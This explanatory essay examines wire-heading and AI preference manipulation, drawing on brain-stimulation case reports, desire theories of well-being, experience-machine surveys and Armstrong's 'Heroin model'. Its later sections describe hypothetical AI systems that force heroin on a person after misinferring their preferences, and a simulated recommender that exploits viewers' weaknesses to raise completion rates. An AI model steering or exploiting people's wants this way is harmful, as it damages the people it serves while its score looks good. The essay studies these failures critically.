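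*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) gives the best description of long-term use. Doctors had implanted an electrode in the right side of a 48-year-old woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She heightened the sensation by running the device continuously at 75% of its maximum amplitude and adding short bursts at full power, though these never brought her to orgasm. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She also developed a chronic ulcer on the tip of the finger she used to turn the dial. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

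She often tampered with the device to get more current, so she evidently wanted more than it supplied. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, then demanded the stimulator back soon afterwards. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues also measured physical changes while the current was on, including weakness and loss of sensation on her left side and a rise in the stress hormone cortisol. They concluded that the case showed that deep brain stimulation can be addictive.

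This is only one case, and the electrode was in a different place from Heath's or those in the septal rats. But it is evidence against the idea that wire-heads are easily satisfied. An AI that counted how often the woman turned the dial would have recorded very high demand, reliably met. If it had asked her what she wanted, she would have given one of two answers, depending on when it asked.

### Wanting without liking

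Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, explains cases like hers by dividing reward into parts that usually occur together but rely on different brain mechanisms. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting something. "Wanting" is a motivational pull towards it, which he also calls incentive salience. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he puts quotation marks around "wanting" to separate it from ordinary considered desire, such as wanting to finish a degree. The pull usually matches considered desire, but in addiction it can continue after the person has decided to stop.

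Berridge's group uses rats' facial reactions to measure how much they like a taste, since rats can't rate their own pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and human newborns react similarly. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, review experiments in which this measure of liking did not match the animals' motivation. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation, rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment of sweetness and, if anything, more disgust. Other experiments tested dopamine, which had been the main candidate for the brain's pleasure chemical. Researchers destroyed nearly all of the dopamine neurons in the relevant pathways, leaving about 1% of normal dopamine levels, and the rats' reactions to sweetness were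 unimpaired.

Results from people mostly suggest that wanting can increase without pleasure. Drugs that raise dopamine can cause compulsive gambling or shopping in patients with Parkinson's disease, but these patients don't typically report intense pleasure. In one modern trial of electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went to see it the day after his operation. Another wanted to take up bowling again, twelve years after she had stopped. The researchers reported no pleasure from the stimulation itself.

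Berridge and Kringelbach note that Heath's patient B-19 is never quoted as saying that the stimulation felt good. The claims of pleasure come mostly from the experimenter's descriptions. The electrode made B-19 want more stimulation, and it made him want sex more rather than serving as a substitute for it. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that most so-called pleasure electrodes produced a "sham reward", a strong pull that observers, and perhaps sometimes the patients themselves, mistook for pleasure. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds left open whether all the sites that animals would stimulate had anything like pleasure in common.

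Some evidence goes against this rereading. The lack of a quote from a patient saying he enjoyed the stimulation is weak evidence that he didn't, especially in reports from that period, and Heath did report pleasure. The case report on Portenoy's patient describes her sensations as pleasurable. Mind Hacks also mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" feeling he got from switching his implant on and off. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may produce real pleasure, and they have no doubt that some relieve pain or distress, which might be enough to keep a person pressing the button. But the distinction between wanting and liking doesn't depend on how one reads Heath, because the rat experiments separate the two directly.

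If Berridge is right, craving is also easier to produce than pleasure. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes him and Terry Robinson describing the brain systems behind wanting as "large and robust" and those behind liking as "smaller and fragile". In rats, each known site where a drug injection can intensify liking is about a cubic millimetre. At one such site in the nucleus accumbens, opioid drugs at least double pleasure reactions to sugar. Farther back in the same structure, they halve those reactions but still increase the motivation to eat. An AI that placed its electrodes according to how hard people worked for the current would have many places to choose from, and most of them might not give pleasure.

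Effort can mislead even without an implant. Berridge describes people addicted to cocaine who would work for doses too low for them to feel, and chose these doses over salt water. In another experiment, thirsty volunteers were shown happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, than volunteers shown neutral faces, though their ratings of their own mood didn't change.

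### When wire-heading wins

A scoring rule that adds up the strength of satisfied wants therefore needs a way to measure strength. If the AI measures it by effort, wire-heading scores extremely high. In his session, B-19 wanted something enough to press a button about 1,500 times, and each time he got it at once. Each pulse satisfied the want in the sense relevant to S(w, p), because the world became as he wanted it, whether or not he enjoyed it.

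Even here, an AI could score higher than it would by wire-heading someone if it made them want the existing world with strength 100, an option that discussions of wire-heading seldom consider. The contented person in the invented comparison had only weak wants, but the scoring rule allows strong ones. A person who wanted the existing world that strongly would score 100, two points more than the wire-head, and would need no current. If anything prevents this, it is how the brain works. Berridge and Kringelbach note that wanting tends to dominate while an animal is seeking something, and liking while it is consuming it, sometimes followed by satiety. People may be unable to crave what they already have. Repeated stimulation avoids this problem because each pulse leaves the person wanting the next. So wire-heading is the best outcome for an AI that measures strength by effort, adds it up without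 a ceiling or diminishing returns, can't gain more by piling up cheap objects, and can't make people crave the status quo.

If strength means felt pleasure instead, the AI would still do best to act directly on the brain, but it would have to find the small sites where it can intensify liking. This would be full wire-heading, producing pleasure as well as craving. The pleasure might not last. Berridge and Kringelbach think repeated drug use may make people want a drug more even as they like it less. An AI that maximised pleasure would have to overcome that tendency or keep changing its method.

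If a preference's strength is measured by what people want on reflection, wire-heading looks worse, at least if the result resembles Portenoy's patient, who sometimes asked for protection from her own stimulator. But a sufficiently capable AI whose target moves with people's preferences could also change what they want on reflection, leaving a person who craved the current and fully approved of craving it. The evidence from electrodes doesn't show whether this is possible, because none of the reported patients had their considered views changed to match their cravings.

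Wire-heading is only one outcome that rules rewarding prediction or simplicity could favor. A person who only turns a dial is quite predictable, but so is a person who always follows a fixed routine, which doesn't require surgery. A desire for "whatever exists" can be described at least as briefly as a desire for "current through this wire".

Rules with a ceiling favour contentment with whatever already exists, and rules that count only frustration favour having no wants. Wire-heading may do especially badly under the frustration-only rules. If the AI checks for unmet wants from moment to moment, it may find one most of the time in someone who reaches for the button every seven seconds, and the invented figure of 2 for the craving's frustration would then be much too low.

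Wire-heading is also harder to bring about than some other changes to people's preferences. It requires an operation to implant an electrode, equipment that works for decades and a person who doesn't resist, whereas lowering someone's expectations may take only conversation. An AI that can talk to people but can't operate on them would have to choose among the preferences it can create by talking, and a craving for electric current probably isn't one of them.

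## When changing what someone wants does them wrong

Calling wire-heading a degenerate optimum assumes that the person has lost something. The AI's score shows no loss, because the person wants electrical current to the brain and gets it. Anyone who thinks there is a loss needs a standard for how well a life goes other than the AI's scoring rule.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorts theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists think the best life is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists think that, regardless of what people want, some things are good for them, such as knowledge or being a good parent, and others are bad for them, such as being deceived or manipulated.

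An objective list theorist can easily condemn wire-heading, because changing what someone wants doesn't change what is on the list. But somebody has to write the list, and Soares doubted that anyone could finish one. Desire theorists have a harder time condemning wire-heading, because the AI's score is based on a simple version of their own theory.

### An addiction with unlimited supplies

Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour, but Parfit promises you ample supplies for life. You spend the rest of each day as you do now.

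A summative theory adds up all of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. Suppose that your morning desire for the injection has strength 50 and your wish not to be an addict has strength 5 (the numbers are invented). Each day you gain 50 from the injection and lose 5 from the frustrated wish, a net gain of 45, so on a summative theory Parfit has made you better off by addicting you. He finds this implausible, since all you have gained is a strong desire and the means to meet it.

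Parfit points out that desire theorists can't just ignore desires that people would rather not have. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire for it to stop, and would rather not have that desire either. If that desire didn't count, desire theorists couldn't say that great pain is bad for anyone. Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become a drug addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. Both of these global preferences count against the drug, and the cravings an addict has each morning are left out.

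In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Chris Heathwood defends summative theories against Parfit's drug case. He doubts that anyone could strongly want something, know they were getting it, still want it while it happened, and feel no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant, he argues, the drug is much like a healthy food that a friend introduces you to and you then crave and eat every day. He also thinks the word "addiction" biases the reader, since a standard textbook defines addiction by distress or harm, and Parfit has removed both. Heathwood compares your remaining wish not to be hooked to an aversion to innocent pleasures picked up from a severe religious upbringing, and he doesn't see why such a weak wish should outweigh a stronger desire that you fulfil every morning.

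Evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately makes Parfit's example of the addict more plausible, and Heathwood himself holds that desire guarantees pleasure in only one sense of "desire". His comparison with food therefore helps defend an AI that creates a craving only if the AI also supplies pleasure.

### Judging a life by the wants it contains

Global preferences seem to offer good protection against wire-heading, but only as long as the AI doesn't change them. Portenoy's patient at times begged for someone to limit her access to her stimulator, so at least at those times, she would count as worse off for having it. But Parfit's method of comparing lives gives the AI a reason to change people's global preferences.

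Suppose you stay at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regret it. Your lack of regret doesn't show that you had the better evening, because you might never have regretted the party either, and then each evening would count as better than the other. Parfit's solution is to compare the strength of the preferences you would have had in each alternative. If you would have been mildly glad to have gone out, but are very glad to have stayed in, you had the better evening by staying in.

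The two lives are judged by different preferences. Left alone, the programmer in Yudkowsky's table would be mildly glad of a life with some X in it. If an AI changed all his preferences, including his global ones, he might be overjoyed with a life among iron atoms. On Parfit's method, the second life would be better for him. Parfit wasn't writing about manipulation, and he doesn't think desire theorists can simply dismiss imaginary cases of bizarre preferences, such as Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass.

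Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. If you accept, you can never go back to your old life. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want everything in the new life and stop missing the old one, and you will end up with far more of what you want than you have now. Heathwood accepts the awkward conclusion that this life would be better for him, but he says that he would refuse the offer and that refusing doesn't seem irrational.

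He has reasons for not judging the new life by the wants you have in your actual life. Someone who is happy enough with their usual food, and has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine, might love it after one meal. Yet the meal would count as a mistake if we judged it by the wants they would have had without trying it. Judging by your actual wants would also make the verdict on the billionaire's offer depend on your answer, because whichever life you chose would become your actual life and set the standard. A fixed-target objective stops the verdict from changing with your choice, but it still gives the wrong answer about the food.

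If Heathwood is right, an AI could improve people's lives by replacing their wants, and people could still reasonably refuse. So a change can benefit someone and still wrong them. For example, a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating after the patient has refused, even if the operation succeeds.

### The case for wire-heading

A hedonist can defend wire-heading on the grounds that things are good or bad for a person only through how their life feels, and a wire-headed person's life feels wonderful to them. They don't miss their friends or their work. On this view, friendship and achievement were good for them because of the pleasure they brought, and the electrical current now supplies more pleasure, more reliably. An outsider may be horrified, but that doesn't change how the life feels to the person living it.

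Hedonists still have to explain why most people recoil from the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to conflict with hedonism. If so, people may want real friends because real friends have usually made them happy, and they keep wanting them even when offered a more efficient source of happiness. The entry objects that this argument relies on a contested theory of motivation, and that people who turn down a more pleasant life seem to be evidence against that theory.

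Even hedonists may have moral reasons to refuse to enter a bliss machine. A utilitarian who cares about everyone's pleasure should usually stay out, since she could produce more pleasure by persuading two other people to enter than by entering herself. An AI that wire-headed everyone, and provided for future generations too, would remove this reason.

Still, the hedonist's case covers only wire-heading that feels good. It doesn't support an AI that measures satisfaction by effort and fills the world with people who press buttons without enjoying it. Parfit also describes a form of hedonism on which the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric but confused. By this standard he was better off in pain, and an AI couldn't have improved his life with an electrode unless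 it also changed his preference.

### Nozick's machine

*The Experience Machine* (Robert Nozick, 1974) contains the best-known argument against hedonism. Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, and once inside you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay out for their sake. Nozick thinks you wouldn't plug in, and concludes that something besides experience matters to you.

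Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Unlike preference steering, the tank leaves people's wants as they are and deceives them about whether the world meets those wants. An AI that changes what people want need not deceive anyone. The programmer who loves iron atoms really has iron atoms, so he isn't cut off from reality. Nozick's point about being a certain sort of person applies much better to him. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* brings the thought experiment closer to wire-heading by using a machine that gives "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" throughout an abnormally long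 life, and argues from it against programming a superintelligence to maximise pleasure.

In a 1989 version of the argument, Nozick adds that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. Without that claim, his argument would be much less useful against an AI that tries to satisfy preferences. If connection to reality mattered only because people wanted it, the AI could meet the objection by removing the desire.

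### What people say they would choose

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed undergraduates about the experience machine, which Nozick had not done. He suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave the life they know, so he reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, says your brain has been plugged into an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. One group of students heard nothing about their real lives. Another was told that they were really in a maximum security prison, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

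In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tested Nozick's scenario on first-year philosophy and marketing students. He gave other students a version designed to remove bias. In it, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. The students judged which life would be best for Boris from now on. Richard Rowland kept most of this story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) but made Boris equally happy either way. In *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), participants considered a machine for themselves, and some also read that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own.

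| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 16% | Weijers |
| Already plugged in, real life not described | 24 students | 46% | The Chronicle of Higher Education |
| Already plugged in, really in prison | 24 students | 87% | The Chronicle of Higher Education |
| Already plugged in, really rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% | The Chronicle of Higher Education |
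| Boris, happier in the machine | 77 students | 55% | Rowland |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 people online | 10% | Rowland |
| Machine for oneself | 140 people online | 42% | Weijers |
| Same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 people online | 68% | Weijers |

(The group sizes for De Brigard's study come from Weijers. Rowland gives 82 students for the Boris scenario, but Weijers's own notes have 77, which fits the reported 54.5%.)

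Only 16% of people would enter Nozick's machine, but about half of De Brigard's students would stay in one, even if leaving meant living as a millionaire. If people simply valued reality above pleasure, their starting point shouldn't matter much. De Brigard and Weijers both attribute the difference to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion as another possible influence. The prison result, which people sometimes quote alone, is weaker evidence because someone who cared a great deal about reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell.

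Status quo bias doesn't explain the whole difference in acceptance. Weijers changed Nozick's scenario into the Boris one in steps. Clearing up irrelevant details raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change directly tests the bias, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

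Rowland objects that Boris had much more fun in the machine. Someone could think that reality matters but that enough pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland held pleasure equal, 73 of his 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study severely flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That was a design mistake, but it can't explain much of the result. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

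There is also a dispute about whether the preference for a familiar life is a bias. Basil Smith, whose work Weijers discusses, argues that people are rationally holding on to things they value, such as their relationships. The 2019 results fit his argument well, since acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when staying outside no longer meant staying with family and friends. An AI that wire-headed a whole population would put each remaining person in the same position, because their family and friends would no longer be outside.

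A pill may be a better model of wire-heading than Nozick's experience machine, because it can change how a person feels without changing what they perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. So refusal is less universal than Nozick assumed, and some people refuse for reasons other than wanting contact with reality. But all these participants were given a choice, and some declined in every survey, even when the alternative was prison. An AI that aims to satisfy whatever preferences people end up with has no reason to ask before changing them.

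### Sour grapes

People's wants often change without their consent, usually with no AI involved. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour anyway. He calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available. If people have learned from poverty not to want much, he argues, a society can't prove that it treats them justly by pointing out that they have what they want.

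An AI could exploit this tendency without operating on people or even talking to them. It could keep something out of their reach until they stopped wanting it, and then score well for satisfying the wants that remained. Nobody planned the fox's change of taste, but here the AI would bring about the change and benefit from it.

But it can't be wrong in general to want less, or to want what one can get. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and, after a year or two, stop missing the road. Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to need little. Elster distinguishes this deliberate self-shaping from the fox's change of taste, which happens without its awareness. Other changes leave people wanting more. A man with a fear of crowds may want only to stay at home, and after successful therapy he wants to go out. An AI that served the preferences he had before treatment would keep delivering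 his groceries so that he could stay in. Schools also give children new wants, such as a taste for algebra or poetry, that they seldom asked for.

The swimmer and the fox have both come to want what they can have. Telling them apart requires looking at how their wants changed, or at what each thinks of the change.

### Four tests

Several tests could separate legitimate changes to what someone wants from illegitimate ones, and three cases show how the tests differ. In the first, an AI implants an electrode in a woman's brain without asking and alters her considered views so that she approves of craving the current. In the second, a monk trains for ten years to want fewer possessions. In the third, a man who loves steak reads a sound argument about how farms treat cattle and loses the desire to eat meat.

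| Test | Wire-heading | Ascetic training | Persuasive argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would the person have agreed to the new wants beforehand? | Usually not | Yes | Often not |
| Does the person approve afterwards? | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Would the person beforehand have accepted the method? | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if the argument is honest |
| Can the person still go back? | Perhaps only in theory | Usually | Usually |

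Requiring people to agree before an AI changes what they want rules out most wire-heading, though a convinced hedonist might consent. Because the agreement has to come first, the AI can't obtain it by making the change. But the requirement also rules out changes that come from learning something, if the person doesn't already want them. A steak lover might say he would hate to become a vegetarian because he hasn't yet heard the argument that would persuade him.

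Approval afterwards avoids this problem, and people rely on it all the time in ordinary life ("you'll thank me later"). But it fails when the change itself produces the approval. In the wire-heading case, the AI also produced the woman's approval. Likewise, everyone who takes Heathwood's complacency pill will be glad of their new life, whatever it is like.

The difference can be put in terms of evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that monastic training is good for a particular monk. If 90% of the monks it suits approve afterwards, and 40% of those it doesn't suit, then hearing that this monk approves should raise the observer's confidence:

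0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

If a pill makes 99% of people approve whether or not the new life suits them, the same calculation gives 0.5, so their approval is no evidence that the life suits them. An argument also tends to make people approve of it, since those who accept it believe its conclusion. But if people have time to check, bad arguments should convince fewer of them than good ones, so their agreement is still some evidence that the argument is good.

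Judging a change by whether the person approves of it afterwards could make matters worse. An AI that had given someone only the craving would fail this test if the person, like Portenoy's patient, asked for help resisting it. The AI could pass by also changing what the person thought about the craving, so a test meant to protect people would give it a reason to alter them more thoroughly.

Keeping people able to go back is a useful safeguard against mistakes, but the ability can be empty. Nozick's original machine lets its users out every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose their next two years of experiences. They can leave, yet someone who has just spent two years in bliss is hardly likely to. Some good changes are also hard to undo. Nobody can decide to forget how to read, and a person who has understood an argument can't easily return to never having heard it. A strict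 rule of reversibility would forbid these, while allowing a manipulation that wears off after a week. (Whether an AI should ever hold people to their earlier values is a further dispute.)

Of the four tests, whether the person accepts the method of change seems the most promising. The monk chose his training, and the steak lover probably thinks that evidence and argument are fair ways to change his mind, even if he dislikes their conclusion. The fox would presumably be embarrassed to learn why it had stopped wanting grapes. The test doesn't depend on whether a change is chemical or verbal. A depressed patient may welcome a drug that restores her interest in other people, but few people would welcome a conversation meant to manipulate them, even if everything said in it was true.

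The test has to use the standards people held before the AI acted. Otherwise the AI could change their standards first and then meet them. Some of those earlier standards will be bad. A cult member may reject every outside argument, including those that would free him. People also have no standards yet for many of the methods an AI might use. Most people know whether they would accept a brain electrode, but few have considered whether a music service may spend a month reordering their songs to change what they like.

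## How a system that treats preferences as fixed can still steer them

An AI with a fixed-target objective gains nothing by giving people new wants, because it scores every outcome by preferences settled in advance. But the AI usually has to work out what those preferences are, and a mistake in doing so can bring back the incentive to change what people want. Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post *Heroin model* describes an AI that treats a person's preferences as a historical fact it can't alter. The AI still forces heroin on the person, because it has concluded that their preferences favour heroin.

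### The heroin model

The AI learns what a person wants by studying what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It can either force heroin on the person or refrain. The person then responds in one of five ways, ranging from strongly seeking out heroin, through indifference, to strongly avoiding it. These responses have a negligible effect on how well things go, and matter to the AI only as evidence of what the person wants.

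In Armstrong's story, the person will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and will moderately avoid it if the AI refrains. The AI starts without this information, but has a pool of candidate utility functions, as in Dewey's scheme for value learning. Five are simple, describing someone whose attitude to heroin is the same whatever the AI does. Armstrong writes these U(++), U(+), U(0), U(−) and U(−−), running from a strong desire for heroin to a strong desire to avoid it. Twenty more are compound. For example, U(++,−) describes someone who strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on them, but otherwise mildly prefers to avoid it.

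Armstrong's scores fit a simple rule if we number the attitudes from 2 for ++ down to −2 for −−. Forcing heroin on someone scores the number for their attitude afterwards. Refraining scores minus the number for their attitude when left alone, since someone who dislikes heroin is better off without it.

| What the person might want | Force heroin | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U(−−) | −2 | 2 |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 |
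| U(++) | 2 | −2 |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 |

Armstrong gives the AI sensible beliefs to start with. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to U(−−) and 0.45 to U(−), so it is at least 90% confident that heroin is bad for the person. Even if the whole of the remaining 0.1 belonged to U(++), the expected utilities would be

EU(force) = 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

EU(refrain) = 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

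Other candidates share that 0.1, so forcing heroin actually scores below −1.15 and refraining scores above 1.15. The AI leaves the person alone.

Now suppose that before acting, the AI learns all about how people behave, including what this person would do in either case. It also assumes that the person is rational, so that each response shows exactly what they want in that situation. Only U(++,−) fits both responses. The other 24 candidates each get at least one response wrong and drop to zero, so U(++,−) rises to a probability of 1, however unlikely it seemed before:

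EU(force) = 2

EU(refrain) = 1

The AI forces heroin on the person. As in Yudkowsky's table, satisfying a strong want scores more than satisfying a weak one. But here the AI has a single fixed target, U(++,−), which contains two attitudes, and the AI's action decides which of them counts. If the state of the world w determines people's preferences p, the score S(w, p) depends on w alone, and the AI can wrongly treat it as a fixed preference about the world. So an AI can score outcomes by the preferences people have in those outcomes, even though its designers took care to avoid this.

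### Why better prediction makes the AI worse

The AI left the person alone when it had little information about people, and forced heroin on them once it could predict their behaviour perfectly. Its predictions are correct, but its human model, the assumption about how behaviour reflects what the person wants, is wrong. Armstrong corrects the model by assuming that forced heroin overwrites the person's preferences, so they will seek more of it whatever they wanted before. Their craving is then no evidence about their original preferences.

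The mild avoidance still rules out every candidate except U(−) and four compound candidates that share its second half. Those four had a combined starting probability of at most 0.1, so U(−) now has a probability of at least 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Refraining scores 1 under all five remaining candidates, while forcing heroin scores at most 0.82 × (−1) + 0.18 × 2, or about −0.45. With the same starting beliefs and the same data, the AI now leaves the person alone.

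Many systems assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose well but sometimes slip at random. This assumption is more forgiving than perfect rationality, but it wouldn't necessarily help. Say a person gives the response that fits their preferences 80% of the time, and each of the other four responses 5% of the time. Observing one craving after forced heroin and one mild avoidance without it is then 16 times as likely under U(++,−) as under U(−). If U(++,−) started at only 0.001, U(−) would still be ahead after two such pairs of observations, but after three, U(++,−) would be about nine times as probable. Heroin pushes the person in the same direction every time, so its effects don't average out as random slips would. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, noting that repeated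 suboptimal actions throw off the inference.

The mistake also depends on which utility functions are in the pool of candidates. If the pool had held only the five simple ones, none would have fitted both responses, and the AI would have had a sign that its assumptions were wrong. But designers can't just leave out compound preferences, because people have them. For example, most people want insulin only if they have diabetes.

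One reader of the post imagined a drug that does nothing except cure its own very bad withdrawal symptoms. There is no reason to start taking it, but someone who has started has a good reason to continue. Another reader replaced the heroin with a sock. If getting a single sock from the AI makes someone go looking for another, then under the formulas, the AI should give them the first sock, which seems acceptable. The numbers are the same for the sock and the heroin, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other must be relying on a view about which wants count.

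A third reader asked why designers would tell an AI that heroin is bad but not that manipulation is bad. Armstrong answered that, according to its own model, the AI isn't manipulating anyone and is just doing what the person's desires indicate. A rule against manipulation would therefore do little unless it came with a better model of humans.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Armstrong thinks the AI couldn't discover its error however long it watched people, because a sufficiently complicated utility function makes any behaviour look rational. In his view, an AI can't derive what people want from what they did.

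Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a man orders fish every Friday. He may like fish and choose sensibly. He may care about nothing and order fish by reflex. Or he may hate fish and reliably choose whatever he will like least. All three explanations predict the same orders, so even an observer who knew what the man would do in every possible situation couldn't choose between them. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

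Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. The crude explanations of the man's orders are about as short as possible, because they need little more than a description of what he does. A realistic explanation, on which he likes some fish but also orders out of habit and sometimes misjudges his appetite, has to specify more, so a preference for simplicity tends to favour the crude ones. And for any realistic explanation, there is another of about the same length that reverses both the person's wants and the way they act on them, so simplicity doesn't distinguish between them.

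These lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the realistic explanation could be the shortest in a specially chosen language. They rely on "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define. Their result also concerns only what an AI can infer from behaviour without further assumptions. People often agree about when someone is irrational, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

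Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. They think a full list of such normative assumptions would be far too long to write by hand. An AI trained on human writing would come across many of them, including the common view that an addict's cravings aren't what the addict really values. This probably makes the wildest misreadings less likely. But the AI would still need another normative assumption, that what people write about addiction is a guide to their values and what addicts do is a symptom.

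Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a system that can exploit people's weaknesses as well as satisfy their wants. Each day it recommends one of 1,000 videos, and it earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that match the user's tastes to some degree and another five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit the user's weaknesses. Both kinds of feature make the user more likely to finish the video, but only a match with their tastes benefits the user.

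A recommender with full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but their average reward was about −2.4, where zero is the value of spending the time on something else. Another recommender always chose the video the user would like best. Users finished only 46% of its choices, but their average reward was about +3. A recommender that started with information only about users' tastes became worse for them as it learned their weaknesses.

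This recommender was designed to maximise completed views, so it didn't need a false belief about what users enjoyed. But a value learner that assumed viewers were rational would treat every completed video as a sign of enjoyment, and would probably make similar choices. The amount of harm in the simulation depends on numbers Gorman and Armstrong chose, so it isn't an estimate of the harm a real recommender does. They also mention a field experiment in which researchers found that people sometimes click links because they are having trouble finding what they want.

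### A utility function and the same one minus 1,000

A commenter on *Heroin model* denied that the AI would be making the person's preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter proposed altering U(++,−) by subtracting 1,000 whenever the AI has forced heroin on the person. Someone with the altered utility function would behave exactly like someone with the original, because the AI, not the person, chooses whether to force heroin. Once on heroin, they would still seek more, since all their remaining options have lost the same 1,000 points. The AI therefore cannot tell which function is right, however much it observes the person. Forcing heroin scores 2 under the original function and −998 under the altered one, while refraining scores 1 under both. The commenter concluded that the AI's behaviour is undefined, because it depends on which function the AI's prior favours.

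Armstrong and Mindermann note that adding a constant to a whole utility function is harmless because it doesn't change which outcomes are better than others. A constant added to only one branch, however, can change which branch is better. Armstrong's pool contained no functions shifted on a single branch, so the comparison of 2 with 1 came from his scoring rule, and nothing the person did supports it.

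Armstrong agreed that an AI needs some kind of normalisation rule to put different utility functions on the same scale before it compares them. He wondered whether the same rule could compare the branches of a compound function. The commenter proposed looking at what the person tries to bring about. Suppose some event X happens whenever the AI gives heroin, and the person can affect X. They will try to cause X if it makes things better for them, and try to prevent it if it makes them 1,000 points worse off. If they do neither, the AI should treat the two branches as equally good, and then it has no incentive to bring X about.

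The choice of normalisation can decide what the AI does. In the last two rows below, the AI counts the share of the person's wants that it can meet, and the figure of 0.6 for their ordinary wants is invented:

| How the AI compares the branches | Heroin | No heroin | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of attitude, as in Armstrong's model | 2 | 1 | Forces heroin |
| The same, minus 1,000 after heroin | −998 | 1 | Refrains |
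| Equal, because the person never tried to affect X | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| Share of wants met, with unlimited heroin | 1 | 0.6 | Forces heroin |
| Share of wants met, with half the heroin the addict demands | 0.5 | 0.6 | Refrains |

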